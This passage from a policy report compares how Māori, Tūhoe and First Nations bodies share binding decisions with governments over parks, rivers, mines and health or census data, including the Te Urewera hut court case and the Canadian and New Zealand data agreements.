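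A motion then needs the support of at least 80% of the members present and voting, and of at least two of the minister's appointees. When all nine members vote, a motion needs eight votes, because 80% of nine is 7.2. Those votes can come from six Tūhoe and two Crown appointees, or from five and three.

The results change when some members are absent. A meeting needs at least six members, including two from each side and the chair or deputy chair.

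| Voting members (Tūhoe + Crown) | Votes needed | Smallest combinations that carry a motion | "No" votes that block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 3 | 8 of 9 | 6 + 2 or 5 + 3 | Any two |
| 6 + 2 | 7 of 8 | 5 + 2 | One Crown or two Tūhoe |
| 5 + 3 | 7 of 8 | 5 + 2 or 4 + 3 | Any two |
| 4 + 2 | 5 of 6 | 3 + 2 | One Crown or two Tūhoe |
| 3 + 3 | 5 of 6 | 3 + 2 or 2 + 3 | Any two |

The requirement for two Crown votes has no effect when all members attend, because a motion cannot get the eight votes it needs without them. If one Crown appointee is absent, the requirement lets either of the other two block a motion alone.

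Abstentions also affect the two sides differently. If two of the three Crown appointees abstain, a motion fails even when the other seven members vote yes, because it needs at least two Crown votes. The motion would pass if two Tūhoe appointees abstained instead, since the Act sets no minimum number of Tūhoe votes. On a literal reading, the three Crown appointees could carry a motion while all six Tūhoe appointees abstained.

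The chair protects Tūhoe from that, because the chair alone decides whether a vote happens. The Board's decisions are joint in the strict sense. Tūhoe appoint two-thirds of its members but can't outvote the Crown, while they can keep a question off the ballot, and any two of their six members can defeat a motion by voting against it.

### Deadlock, money and override

The Act has no tiebreaker for failed motions. The chair may appoint a mediator but has no casting vote, so the status quo continues and the side that prefers it can wait.

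The Board also cannot approve the management plan unless the chair of the Tūhoe trustees and the Minister both recommend approval. If they disagree, the draft goes back to the Board, which may revise it and ask again any number of times. Until the Board approved its first plan, the 2003 national park plan stayed in force wherever it was consistent with the Act's purpose and principles, so anyone satisfied with how the park had been run would have lost little from delay.

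Funding can also limit the effect of the Board's decisions. The chief executive of Te Uru Taumatua, the Tūhoe iwi authority, and the Director-General of Conservation split the Board's own budget equally unless they agree otherwise. They also prepare an annual operational plan, which the Board can accept or reject. But the amount each side contributes to the operational work is "solely at the discretion" of the funder, and the officials have to carry out the plan only as far as funding makes it practicable. If the government lost a vote on pest control, for example, it could decline to pay for the work.

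A minister can't simply reverse the Board's decisions. The Minister may approve the release of a biological control organism after consulting the Board, but only if the release doesn't conflict with the management plan. Local councils keep their ordinary statutory powers. Parliament can change the arrangement, as it can any statute. The Act also required an independent review of the Board, including its voting rule and funding, to begin after five years.

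Tūhoe have gained more day-to-day control than their Board seats alone would suggest. Te Uru Taumatua, the iwi authority, runs operations on the Board's behalf, according to the Department of Conservation's *A new lease of life for Waikaremoana Holiday Park* (2026), a joint release about the transfer of the lakeside park to the authority. In the release, a senior official called Te Uru Taumatua "much better placed" than the department to make the investment the park needs.

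### The dispute over the huts

The most serious test of the Act came from a decision on which the Board, Te Uru Taumatua and the Crown agreed. In 2022 the Board decided to remove the Department of Conservation's backcountry huts, and the department's Director-General, Penny Nelson, supported the removal. That October, contractors or staff directed by Te Uru Taumatua burned down 29 of the 53 huts, according to the Gisborne Herald's *Judge rules Urewera hut destruction decision-making process unlawful* (2023). Nine of the huts had housed only the department's conservation workers.

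Wharenui Tuna, a Tūhoe man from Te Whakatāne hapū who had used the huts since childhood, took the Board, Te Uru Taumatua and the Director-General to the High Court. In November 2022 he won an interim order against further demolition. Another ten huts burned down anyway (RNZ, 2023). Te Uru Taumatua denied responsibility, and the police investigated.

In December 2023 Justice Downs ruled largely for Tuna. The Act allowed demolition, he held, and the case concerned only how the parties had decided on it. Franks Ogilvie's *Case brief* (2025), a law firm's summary, sets out the grounds:

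- The Crown still owned the huts and could demolish them only in line with an annual operational plan. There was none for 2021/22 or 2022/23, because the Crown and Te Uru Taumatua had disagreed over them. In August 2023 they approved plans for those years after the fact, and the judge refused to accept that a plan could work backwards.
- Section 5 of the Act requires decision-makers to protect native ecosystems, Tūhoetanga (Tūhoe identity and culture) and public access as far as possible. The Crown argued that these principles were aspirations. The judge held that they were binding. He would have given the Board and the Crown considerable leeway in applying them, but neither had tried to explain how removing the huts was consistent with them.
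- Tuna's claim about consultation failed. The Act requires consultation on some other matters, and the judge would not read in a duty to consult on this one.

The Board and Tūhoe said in a joint statement, Scoop's *Te Urewera Board And Tūhoe Look To The Future After Court Resolution*, that many of the huts being removed were near the end of their lives and costly to keep safe. Many Tūhoe also saw the huts as a symbol of the national park that had shut them out of decisions about their own home. The judge accepted that the Board held this view, which might well have influenced the ruling if the Board had offered it as a justification under section 5 at the proper time.

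In June 2024 the High Court declared the decision-making unlawful but refused Tuna's request for heavier remedies. The version of the statement on the iwi's site, Ngāi Tūhoe's *Te Urewera Board and Tūhoe look to the future after Court resolution* (2024), calls the decision "technically unlawful". That understates the ruling, because the court had also found a breach of the Act's central principles. The parties said they now had a compliant annual plan that included finishing the removal programme. An appeal and a cross-appeal followed, but the parties abandoned both in June 2025 (de Bruin, 2025, *Te Uru Taumatua withdraws Te Urewera hut court appeal*), so the 2023 judgment stands.

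Some of the sharpest criticism came from within Tūhoe. Matt Te Pou, a former Board member, told de Bruin that many Tūhoe had no say before the huts were removed. He also objected that Kirsti Luke was both chief executive of Te Uru Taumatua and chair of the Board, so one person led both the body giving directions and the body carrying them out. He and Tuna described overgrown tracks and spreading pests. The court had heard similar evidence from a pest control contractor, who said she lost her contract because trappers had nowhere left to sleep.

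The case shows that joint decision-making can fail to enforce its own rules when both sides want the same outcome. The Act requires the two sides to plan together every year. When they couldn't agree on a plan, they went ahead without one, and neither had reason to complain because both wanted the huts gone. The rules were enforced only because a member of the iwi had lawyers and could spend several years on the case. The binding vote belongs to the body that appoints the members, and people within the group may still need a court to protect them from that body.

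### The Waikato and Whanganui rivers

The Waikato River Authority, which Parliament created in 2010, has ten members. Five river iwi appoint one member each and the Crown appoints the other five, some on the recommendation of local councils, so neither side has a majority. Each side has one co-chair.

The Authority gets its power mainly from Te Ture Whaimana, the vision and strategy for restoring the Waikato, and doesn't run the river itself. The 2010 legislation automatically made Te Ture Whaimana part of the regional policy statement and put it above any conflicting national policy statement, so councils had to bring their own plans into line with it. Councils only have to consider the plans that most co-governance bodies write. The Authority also names half the ordinary members of the panels that hear major applications to take water from the river or discharge into it. The regional council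 names the other half, and the two jointly choose an independent chair, who can break a tie.

The Crown also committed about $210 million over roughly 30 years to clean up the river, and the Authority decides which projects it funds. This puts the Authority in a stronger financial position than Te Urewera Board, because the money doesn't depend on a new agreement each year.

*River Iwi Win Landmark Battle for Awa Protection* (Husband, 2026) reports that river iwi won an Environment Court case that strengthened protection of the Waikato and Waipā rivers under the strategy, Te Ture Whaimana. Because the strategy ranks above council plans, iwi can enforce it even when they have no seat on the council.

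The Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017 made New Zealand's Whanganui River a legal person "from the mountains to the sea". Two people fill the office of Te Pou Tupua and speak for the river. The iwi with interests in the river nominate one and the Crown nominates the other, so neither side can outvote the other. The Crown also provided a $30 million fund for the river's health.

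But the Act left most decisions about the river with the councils and agencies that already made them. A strategy group of up to 17 people writes a plan for the river. Its members come from iwi, councils, government, power generation, farming, recreation and conservation. Councils making decisions on resource use must have "particular regard" to the plan, which in New Zealand law means they must give it serious attention but may still decide otherwise. The Act transferred the Crown-owned parts of the riverbed to the river but created no ownership of the water. Te Pou Tupua can act as landowner and as advocate, but the Act gives the iwi no vote when a council considers an application to use the water.

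Kukutai and colleagues cite this Act as a precedent for a statute on Māori data. It is a good precedent for recognising something in law on Māori terms, but the Waikato legislation is a better model for control because of its higher-ranking rules and equal panels.

### Gwaii Haanas and the Tahltan agreements

Gwaii Haanas is a protected area in the south of the Haida Gwaii islands, off British Columbia. In a 1993 agreement, the Council of the Haida Nation and Canada each set out their claim to the land and undertook to manage it together despite their disagreement. They do this through the Archipelago Management Board, which began with two members from each government. It now has three from each, after the two governments extended joint management to the surrounding sea.

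The Board works by consensus. If the Haida and federal members clearly disagree, they suspend the decision and any action that depends on it, and refer the matter to the two governments to negotiate in good faith. Neither side can use a casting vote or an independent member to get its way. The Board's decisions cover planning, visitor rules, cultural sites and much of the daily running of the area. Ottawa pays for most of this work through Parks Canada, the federal parks agency, so here too one partner holds most of the money. The two governments shared decisions this way for more than thirty years without first settling who owned the land. Canada recognised Haida Aboriginal title to the land throughout Haida Gwaii in the Big Tide Haida Title Lands Agreement of February 2025.

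British Columbia's Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples Act of 2019 allows the province to share decision-making power with Indigenous groups without setting up a permanent board. Under section 7, the provincial cabinet can authorise an agreement with an Indigenous governing body about a decision that a statute assigns to the province. The agreement can provide for the province and the Indigenous body to decide jointly, or it can require the Indigenous body's consent before the province decides.

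The province signed the first consent agreement in June 2022 with the Tahltan Central Government, whose territory is in the north-west of the province. It covers the environmental assessment of Eskay Creek, a closed gold and silver mine that a company wanted to reopen as an open pit. A second agreement, signed in 2023, covers changes at Red Chris, a working copper and gold mine. The province needs Tahltan consent before it can approve either project.

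Deadlock favours the Tahltan, because neither project can be approved without their consent. A refusal would prevent a new pit at Eskay Creek, but at Red Chris it would stop only the proposed changes and leave the existing mine running. Each agreement covers just one project. A decision elsewhere in Tahltan territory would need another agreement, which the cabinet could decline to authorise.

| Arrangement | Who decides | If the sides disagree | Main limit on the Indigenous say |
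|---|---|---|---|
| Te Urewera | Six Tūhoe and three Crown appointees | No decision; mediation possible | Each side chooses how much operational work to fund |
| Waikato River | Five iwi and five Crown appointees | On consent panels, an independent chair can break a tie | Councils still write and apply their own plans |
| Whanganui River | One iwi and one Crown nominee speak for the river | Neither can outvote the other | Councils can depart from the river strategy |
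| Gwaii Haanas | Three Haida and three federal members | The decision waits while the governments negotiate | Reliance on federal money |
| Tahltan agreements | The province, with Tahltan consent | No approval | One project at a time |

### Does shared authority lead to better results?

There is more research on outcomes for fisheries and conservation than for treaty-based boards. Gutiérrez, Hilborn and Defeo examined 130 co-managed fisheries in 44 countries (*Leadership, social capital and incentives promote successful fisheries*, 2011). Strong local leadership was the best predictor of success, followed by catch quotas, social cohesion and protected areas. Cinner and colleagues studied 42 co-management arrangements in five countries in Africa, Asia and the Pacific (*Comanagement of coral reef social-ecological systems*, 2012). They judged co-management largely successful at meeting social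 and ecological goals, although wealthier users tended to gain more.

Cinner and colleagues found that the design of the institutions strongly affected livelihoods and whether people obeyed the rules, but had little effect on the condition of the reefs. Overfishing depended much more on how close the markets were and how heavily people relied on fishing. This should temper expectations about voting rules, since good rules can settle who has power over a resource without doing much to improve its condition.

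Dawson and colleagues, in *The role of Indigenous peoples and local communities in effective and equitable conservation* (2021), reviewed 169 publications. Where local people controlled conservation, 56% of the studies reported good results for both nature and human well-being, compared with 16% where outsiders controlled it. This difference favours giving communities authority rather than participation alone. But nobody assigned control at random. Communities that win authority may already be better organised or have healthier land, and researchers may prefer to write about successes. None of these three studies isolates the effect of a binding vote.

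Critics object that co-management changes the Indigenous people who take part in it, an effect that outcome scores don't measure. The anthropologist Paul Nadasdy, who spent years with the Kluane First Nation in Yukon, describes this change in *Hunters and Bureaucrats* (2003). To have any influence on decisions about wild sheep, Kluane hunters had to attend meetings, write in officials' language and turn their knowledge into figures that biologists could use. Much of that knowledge concerned proper relations between people and animals, and it was lost in the conversion. On this account, a First Nation can lose its own way of governing even when it gains seats in co-management.

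Graham White's *Indigenous Empowerment through Co-management* (2020) is more favourable. White studied the boards that northern Canadian land claims created for wildlife, land use and environmental regulation. Many of them formally only make recommendations to ministers, but he found that they gave Indigenous peoples substantial influence because ministers usually accept the recommendations. He also acknowledged that the boards work largely like government agencies.

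Nadasdy and White can both be right because they were asking different questions. Nadasdy looked closely at one community, while White looked at a family of institutions. Te Urewera Board's founders seem to have had Nadasdy's worry in mind, since the Act allows the Board to apply Tūhoe concepts such as rāhui, a temporary ban on using a place. Even so, a court faulted the Board for a bureaucratic failing, a missing annual plan.

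### What makes a board binding

The power to make a binding refusal matters more than having seats on a decision-making body. The Tahltan have no seats but can stop a mine. At Te Urewera, a management plan can't go ahead if Tūhoe object, but a council's decision on Whanganui water can proceed despite objections from the iwi.

It also matters what happens by default while the parties disagree, because that determines who benefits from delay. Delay helps the community if a mine can't open without agreement, but it helps supporters of an old park plan if that plan stays in force until a new one is agreed. A drafter who wants both sides to bargain seriously should choose a default that neither finds comfortable. This matters more when the disputed activity is already under way, as it would be with an AI system in daily use.

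Voting thresholds should still work when members are absent. Te Urewera's requirement of two Crown votes seems to matter only when someone misses a meeting. Tūhoe have no equivalent and rely on the chair's control over voting, which protects them only if the chair is willing to use it. A minimum number of votes from each side would be simpler and harder to get around.

A board also needs money that its partner can't withhold after losing a dispute. The Waikato River Authority's long-term fund is the best example among the five. Te Urewera Board can reject a work plan but can't make either funder pay for a better one.

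Finally, it matters who can override these arrangements and how publicly they must do it. New Zealand's Parliament can change any of the three Acts, just as British Columbia's premier proposed changing the Declaration Act in December 2025, but a legislature has to act in public, with a bill, a debate and a recorded vote. A minister who can reject a board's advice by letter, or a council that need only show it gave a plan "particular regard", faces much less public scrutiny.

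## How First Nations and Māori data agreements have worked in practice

Boards like those at Te Urewera and Gwaii Haanas agree on plans that last for years. Data agreements require a steady stream of separate decisions, because each researcher or ministry wants different records for a different purpose. Since about 2010, First Nations in parts of Canada have had a binding say over many of these requests, including those for health records that governments collected and still hold. New Zealand's best-known agreement, between iwi leaders and the national statistics agency, promises that Māori will be heard on equal terms but doesn't give them an equal vote. Most accounts of how well these agreements work come from the organisations that signed them.

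### The First Nations Regional Health Survey

In 1994 the Canadian government left First Nations people living on reserves out of three major population surveys. The Assembly of First Nations formed a committee in 1996 to design its own health survey, according to the First Nations Information Governance Centre's *About FNIGC*. The Centre now coordinates the survey and looks after the national data. Ten independent partners run the survey in their own regions, according to Indigenous Watchdog, a website that follows reconciliation in Canada. The survey's third phase took five years and had more than 20,000 participants, according to the Centre's *National report of the First Nations Regional Health Survey*.

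Each region can appoint one director to the Centre's board. The Assembly can appoint up to two more, but they have no vote.

Communities as well as individuals can refuse to take part. The Centre's sister survey on education and employment let either withdraw consent at any time, according to the First Nations Health Authority's *FNREEES update* (2016). A First Nation could therefore turn interviewers away even if some of its members were willing to talk.

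First Nations control of a survey doesn't guarantee that enough people will answer it. In the third phase, the Ontario team aimed for 4,500 completed questionnaires and got 1,951, from 26 randomly selected First Nations. Chiefs of Ontario's *Research & Data Management* reports this as a 43.4% "success rate". That is the share of the target reached, so it doesn't show how many people refused. But a shortfall this large makes the estimates less precise.

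Outsiders can view the published tables for free and pay for anything more detailed, according to the Centre's *First Nations Data Centre*. They apply online, a coordinator reviews the request, and a Data Steering Committee then has to approve it. The applicant must sign an agreement before seeing any data (the Centre's *Data Request Tool*). Researchers who need individual records, with identifying details removed, have to use them at the Centre's office in Ottawa. The Centre's *Record-level Data at the On-site Data Centre* limits this access to questions that tables can't answer.

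This is possession in the OCAP sense, and of the Canadian cases it comes closest to First Nations deciding alone. But a single national committee approves requests, and a community that let interviewers in doesn't vote on each later request.

### One request in British Columbia, step by step

British Columbia's 2010 agreement covers records that governments already had. The partners are now the provincial health ministry, the federal government and the First Nations Health Authority, which took over federal health programmes for First Nations in the province in 2013. The ministry matches the federal register of people with First Nations status to the province's list of health-care users. The resulting First Nations Client File lets analysts find First Nations patients in records that don't otherwise identify them as First Nations.

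The First Nations Health Authority's *Tripartite Data Quality and Sharing Agreement Annual Report on Progress* (2023) explains how requests for this file work. One request was for an injury project that needed data from six databases, including ambulance, hospital and death records.

1. The applicants fill in a form covering the data they want, their methods, security, likely risks and plans for sharing the results. A research study also needs ethics approval.
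2. A working group from the Health Authority and the province, which meets every two weeks, checks the form and advises on changes.
3. A joint committee decides. It has two votes, one for the Health Authority and one for the ministry, and both have to say yes. Its conditions include that First Nations priorities drive the project and that First Nations people help interpret the results. The committee approved the injury project in 2020.
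4. The ministry signs off on compliance with privacy law. The injury project stalled during the pandemic, and the parties signed its privacy assessment and information-sharing agreement in 2022.
5. Trauma Services BC, the provincial body for injury care, sent its data to the ministry in January 2023 for linking to the Client File. The project team expected its first data that summer, about three years after approval.
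6. Before publishing anything, a team sends it to the committee for review. This includes abstracts, posters and press releases as well as papers.
7. When a project ends, the working group makes sure that the team destroys the linked data. Nobody may use the data for another purpose without going back to the committee's rules on secondary use.

This is joint decision, the third level of say, because both partners must approve a request. By March 2023 the committee had reviewed about 83 requests, and the two sides had always agreed. That may show a healthy partnership, but it may also mean that the working group settles disputes early, or that people don't submit requests they expect to fail.

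The ministry still has the stronger position because it holds the file. The 2010 agreement commits the partners to preparing First Nations to take over "eventual custody, control and management" of their data, but the ministry was still in charge of the file in 2023. The partners' own *Data and Information Governance Case Study* (2021) lists First Nations' access to Client File data among the problems left to solve. The agreement was due to expire in 2020, but the partners extended it twice, to April 2024, while they worked on a replacement.

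The review before publication is less clear than the vote. The Health Authority writes that the committee "requests" drafts for review, but doesn't say whether the committee can stop a paper. *Data Sharing Agreement*, a guide to drafting data-sharing contracts, advises writing review by First Nations into the terms.

The annual report sets no penalty for a breach. If data leaks, provincial privacy law applies, and since February 2023 public bodies in British Columbia have had to notify the people affected and the privacy commissioner when a breach could cause significant harm. That law protects individuals, so a researcher who keeps the data secure but publishes something demeaning about a community hasn't breached it. The committee's review is the main safeguard against that. Destroying the data at the end offers less protection if someone has already trained a model on it.

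The committee doesn't always follow the usual order. In October 2021, because of an analyst's contract, a cancer project received its data under a "special condition" a month before its ethics amendment.

First Nations that want data for their own purposes can get a request signed in three to five days, while some other applicants wait years. The Tahltan Nation asked for baseline data for its five-year health plan, and Cowichan Tribes compared health spending on First Nations people with spending on other residents. Among research requests, projects with the Health Authority as a partner get priority because there aren't enough staff to link data for everyone.

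The best-documented benefit is more accurate counting. When the provincial coroners checked their records of young people's deaths against the Client File, they found 60% more First Nations people among the dead than their own method had. The higher count didn't change their conclusions or recommendations. Monthly data on drug poisoning was probably more useful, because it showed deaths among First Nations people rising by 6.3% in 2022, when drug poisonings in the province as a whole fell by 5%. The file can't identify First Nations people who have no legal status and aren't eligible for it, so they are missing from all these figures.

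### Ontario's agreement and its exception for province-wide data

Chiefs of Ontario, which acts for 133 First Nations, signed its agreement in 2012 with ICES, a research institute that holds health records for the province's 13.5 million people. Federal officials had long given researchers copies of the Indian Register, the list of people with legal First Nations status, without telling First Nations. A provincial cancer agency obtained a copy in 1991 and used it for one of the first studies of cancer among First Nations people in Ontario. No community had consented, but Chiefs of Ontario now accepts that the study showed how useful such research could be.

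Under the new agreement, ICES linked the register to its health records in 2014. *Unlocking First Nations health information through data linkage*, by Walker, Pyper and colleagues, describes the process. Staff first looked for exact matches on name and date of birth, which produced 87% of the links. Software then scored the less certain pairs, and a person in a restricted room checked the doubtful ones. The linkage identified 201,678 people. Before that, ICES could find First Nations patients only by location, which left out anyone living off reserve.

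Researchers who want to use this data for Ontario-wide projects need approval from a First Nations committee. This is consent, the fourth level of say, because researchers propose and the committee can refuse. The committee takes applications twice a year and charges $1,500, with some flexibility for people who can't pay. Researchers who miss the April deadline wait about seven months for a review. In May 2026 the committee wasn't accepting applications.

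Carmen Jones, who directs research at Chiefs of Ontario, said her organisation was evaluating the committee to make it work better. She was speaking on *A Decade of Partnership*, an episode of ICES's own podcast, In Our VoICES. Her interviewer, the ICES scientist Jennifer Walker, said she had seen researchers give up once they realised how complicated the process was. Walker thought this was acceptable because it meant the rules were working. The drawback is that some of those researchers may have had good questions.

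First Nations can ask ICES questions about their own health data for free, according to ICES slides published by the health data network HDRN Canada (2025). This doesn't give them possession of the data. Jones said her team was under pressure to produce analyses for the chiefs, and she found it frustrating that they couldn't do this without having the data itself.

The agreement also lets researchers analyse the whole province without the committee's approval if their results don't identify Indigenous people separately, according to Walker, Lovett and colleagues in *Indigenous health data and the path to healing* (2017). This exception is reasonable for a table of hospital visits, but it would leave a large gap for AI, because a developer could plausibly argue that it covers a model trained on everyone's records. First Nations would then have no say over a system that learned from the records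 of 200,000 of their people and might work badly for them.

The reported benefits are substantial. When Covid arrived, ICES could send First Nations case numbers every week, and later vaccination figures, because the parties had already agreed on the rules. An earlier study of ageing found that First Nations adults became frail about 20 years sooner than other people in Ontario. Walker said this finding helped make the case for a lower age limit for First Nations people when vaccines were scarce. Jones's example of why interpretation matters was a jump in the register's numbers that analysts at the cancer agency couldn't explain, because they didn't know that many people had regained their status when the law changed in 1985.

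### Manitoba's test for stigma

Manitoba comes closer to closing Ontario's gap. Researchers there apply to the Manitoba Centre for Health Policy, a university centre that holds linked records on health, schooling, social services and the courts. The centre's *Manitoba Population Research Data Repository* requires First Nations, Métis or Inuit involvement when a study identifies their people or risks stigmatising them. One sign of that risk is that Indigenous people are over-represented in the group under study. The stigma test could have applied to New Zealand's 2010 analysis of children's future prison costs, which contained no ethnic identifier but still affected Māori heavily.

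A research governance committee at the First Nations Health and Social Secretariat of Manitoba controls access to First Nations data. The committee looks for consent from individuals and from the collective, compliance with OCAP, respect for the First Nation's own ethical standards, and benefits to First Nations, according to a University of Guelph table of review bodies. A study of children's health had to get the committee's consent as its first step, according to *Measuring health equity in First Nations children*, an article in the University of Manitoba's student newspaper, The Manitoban.

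The committee can't approve a project by itself. The university's ethics board and a provincial privacy committee also have to agree, and Manitoba Health's *Health Information Privacy Committee* tells researchers to submit publications to the ministry for review. The Centre for Health Policy promises to seek "partnership and collaboration", which is weaker than a plain right of refusal, although its checklist asks for approval letters from Indigenous representatives where they apply.

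First Nations in Manitoba resolved in September 2017 to link the status register to provincial health records, according to *Creation of First Nations Health Profiles Through Data Linkage in Manitoba*. Two years later, the Secretariat and the Centre for Health Policy published a joint study comparing recent data with results from 2002. Leona Star, who co-led the study, said in a piece carried by Indigenous Watchdog that the gap between First Nations people and other Manitobans had widened on many measures. Control over data let First Nations decide how to document the problem, but fixing it depended on the people who manage hospitals and budgets.

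### What the Canadian agreements cost

| Arrangement | First Nations' level of say | Cost to applicants | Delay | Reported benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional Health Survey | Consent to take part; a First Nations body decides on access | Pay-per-use beyond published tables | Five years for the third phase | Data on people whom federal surveys left out |
| British Columbia | Deciding jointly | Mainly staff time for linking data | Days for First Nations; about three years for the injury project | More accurate counts of deaths |
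| Ontario | Consent, except for province-wide analyses | $1,500 per application, plus analysts' time | Two review rounds a year; closed in May 2026 | Weekly Covid reports |
| Manitoba | Consent where a study identifies or may stigmatise people | Standard access and analysis fees | About four months for all approvals | Evidence of widening health gaps |

First Nations review is only part of the expense. In Manitoba, a publicly funded team doing its own analysis through one remote account pays at least $31,800 for one year of access, the minimum term, whether or not its study involves First Nations. Ontario's $1,500 is small by comparison.

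Steps other than First Nations review also cause delay. Chiefs of Ontario approved the use of the register for a study of mental health services in March 2018, and the interim report came out in October 2021. Most of British Columbia's three-year wait came after the committee's approval. Manitoba's four-month figure covers all the approvals, and the Centre for Health Policy doesn't report the time for First Nations review separately.

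The evidence that these agreements bring benefits is weaker than the evidence about who makes the decisions. Walker and Jones, the two speakers on the ICES podcast, also co-wrote both articles about the Ontario agreement. Jones said nobody had breached the data in thirteen years, but that is one party's assurance about the other party's programme. British Columbia's case study exists because a 2011 agreement requires the partners to evaluate their own work. These accounts are credible on procedures, and it is a good sign that they report delays and gaps. But none of them compares a province's results with what would have happened without an agreement.

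### Federal money for regional centres

All three provincial agreements leave the linked records with a ministry, a university or an institute. The Canadian plan for changing this is to set up regional information governance centres. Each would answer to the First Nations in its region and provide the staff, servers and statistical skills that a community of a few hundred people can't afford alone.

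BC First Nations Data Governance Initiative's *Build Your Own Data Centre* describes a demonstration project in British Columbia in which the participating Nations make all decisions about who may see, share and use their data, and the system logs every access. The Initiative's *About the BC Regional Information Governance Centre (RIGC)* traces the mandate for a permanent centre to a resolution by First Nations in the province.

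The federal government has paid for the preparatory work. The First Nations Information Governance Centre and its regional partners submitted a national strategy in March 2020, and the 2021 federal budget promised $73.5 million over three years for it. The money supported ten regional teams, which asked First Nations what they wanted from a centre. The funding ran out on 31 March 2025.

The Assembly of First Nations' *Implementation of the First Nations Data Governance Strategy* (2025), or Resolution 30/2025, calls on Canada to fund the whole strategy, starting with a network of regional centres and a national centre to coordinate them. The Assembly's executive committee approved it by consensus in November 2025. The resolution also cites Measure 30 of Canada's 2023 action plan on the UN Declaration, which commits the government to "sufficient sustainable support" for Indigenous data sovereignty.

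The resolution can't compel payment. It names no sum or deadline, so a government could claim to have met it with almost any grant. Much of the work depends on this funding. Jones said her research unit had grown from no staff to about 25, all tied to the project for a regional centre. Te Urewera Board also can't compel payment.

### The 2018 census and the Mana Ōrite agreement

Iwi in New Zealand rely heavily on the census, which includes a question for people of Māori descent about which iwi they belong to. Many iwi have no better way to find out how many members they have, how old those members are and where they live.

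In 2018 Stats NZ, the national statistics agency, moved most of the census online. About 83% of people responded, down from about 92% in 2013. Among Māori, about 68% responded. So many answers on iwi membership were missing that Stats NZ decided not to publish them as official statistics, and iwi had to keep planning with numbers from 2013. An independent review by Murray Jack and Connie Graziadei in 2019 found that managers had concentrated on the online form and done too little to reach people who wouldn't use it. Liz Macpherson, the chief executive, announced her resignation when the review came out.

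On 30 October 2019, in her last months in the job, Macpherson signed the Mana Ōrite agreement with the Data Iwi Leaders Group, which represents the National Iwi Chairs Forum on data. "Mana ōrite" means roughly "equal standing". The census failure gave both sides one pressing reason to sign, but the covering letter to Stats NZ's *Mana Ōrite Relationship Agreement* (2021) also describes several years of earlier talks.

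The agreement's central promise is that the parties' views will have "equal explanatory power". According to the letter, each party accepts the other's knowledge and view of the world as equally valid in decisions made under the relationship. Suppose iwi leaders want to count people by whakapapa, or descent, wherever they live, and officials want to count them by their usual address. Under the agreement, officials can't dismiss descent as a mere cultural preference. But if the two sides still disagree, the Government Statistician decides by law which method the census will use.

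The Department of Internal Affairs, which leads on digital government, signed a similar agreement with the same group, the *Mana Ōrite Relationship Agreement* (2021). It is a separate contract and doesn't bind Stats NZ, but it uses the same phrase and shows how few formal mechanisms can support it. The iwi leaders and the government's chief digital officer meet twice a year and approve a shared work programme. The iwi leaders offer "strategic input, guidance, constructive challenge and support", and the department "may" provide money. The parties first try to resolve any dispute face to face, and the agreement names nobody to decide it if that fails.

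The agreement requires joint approval of the work programme. On everything else it provides only for consultation, though this is better than the usual kind because officials have to take Māori reasoning seriously as well as listen to it. Iwi leaders have no vote on those matters if they fail to persuade officials, whereas in British Columbia the Health Authority can stop a request with its single vote.

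### Iwi-led collection in 2023 and Te Whata

The relationship with Stats NZ changed how the next census was run, even though it came without a vote. For 2023, Stats NZ funded iwi groups in Te Tai Tokerau in the far north, Te Whānau-ā-Apanui in the eastern Bay of Plenty and Tairāwhiti on the East Coast to collect census forms from their own communities. Local people who knew the families and the roads did work that Stats NZ had previously done through its own staff or by letter from Wellington.

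The national census response rate rose to about 88%. Among Māori it reached roughly 75%, about seven percentage points higher than in 2018 but well short of Stats NZ's 90% target. It's hard to know how much of the gain was due to iwi, because Stats NZ also hired far more field staff, delivered more paper forms, and extended collection after Cyclone Gabrielle hit Tairāwhiti and other regions weeks before census day. The national figure for Māori also includes many who lived far from any iwi-led team. Other community groups helped gather forms too, including Manurewa Marae in Auckland, where allegations of misuse led to official inquiries.

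Iwi collectors could decide how to approach people, but Stats NZ still set the questions and held the completed forms. When people didn't return a form, Stats NZ filled the gaps with their earlier census answers and government records. People had supplied that information for other reasons, so better coverage doesn't necessarily mean that more people consented.

Iwi have more control over what happens to the results. Te Kāhui Raraunga, the iwi leaders' operational arm, developed Te Whata, a website that presents census data by iwi, with support from Stats NZ. In *Census Release Of Iwi Data A Significant Resource For Te Whata*, Stats NZ announced that the site would carry 2023 figures on individuals and dwellings by iwi affiliation and Māori descent. Anyone who needs a different breakdown can request it through a linked service, Te Ara Takatū. An iwi planning houses for its older members can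 look up how many there are without commissioning a report or waiting for an official to take up the question.

Praise for Te Whata comes largely from Stats NZ and Te Kāhui Raraunga. The website is useful, but it is a modest achievement compared with the shared decision-making that the Māori Data Governance Model calls for. Stats NZ still supplies the data and could stop. In June 2025 the government announced that from 2030 it would replace the traditional census with government records and smaller surveys, which would leave iwi teams with far fewer forms to collect.

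## Surveys and audits of whether institutions follow the principles

The best figures on whether institutions follow Indigenous data principles come from New Zealand, where a researcher used its freedom-of-information law to question 39 public bodies. Most gave no staff time to Māori data, and only two were trying to apply parts of the Māori Data Governance Model. There is much less evidence on whether institutions follow the CARE principles.

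### What the research literature can measure

King, Paki Paki and colleagues (2026), in *Poipoia Te Kākano Kia Puāwai*, reviewed the literature on how people put Māori data sovereignty into practice. Their search returned 2,413 records, of which 32 met their criteria. In these they found 21 Māori concepts, values or practices applied to data. Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) came up most often, followed by rangatiratanga (authority).

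The review counts publications rather than institutions, and any broad database search returns a lot of irrelevant material, so 32 out of 2,413 is not a rate of adoption. A university could publish three papers on data sovereignty without changing how it stores data, and an iwi could run an excellent system without ever writing about it. King and colleagues describe a decade of considerable growth in "scholarship, theorising and advocacy", with many new frameworks and sets of principles, but the review doesn't count how many institutions use them.

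King and colleagues also found less attention in this literature to the priorities of Māori children and young people, disabled Māori, and takatāpui (Māori of diverse genders and sexualities). An agency could therefore follow a published framework closely and still miss what some of the people in its records want.

Brown and colleagues write in *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* that New Zealand's universities have no internal means of tracking the Māori data they hold, and so don't know what they have or how much. Their paper is conceptual rather than an audit of repositories, but if they are right, nobody can yet work out what share of this data meets the CARE principles, because there is no list to sample from.

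Brown and colleagues cite a 2023 study of the country's research data by Sterling and colleagues, who found that data about Māori often falls short of CARE and of Māori data sovereignty frameworks. The paper gives no figure for how often. Sterling and colleagues also found that large portions of research data in general weren't FAIR, so some of the poor handling of Māori data probably reflects poor handling of research data overall.

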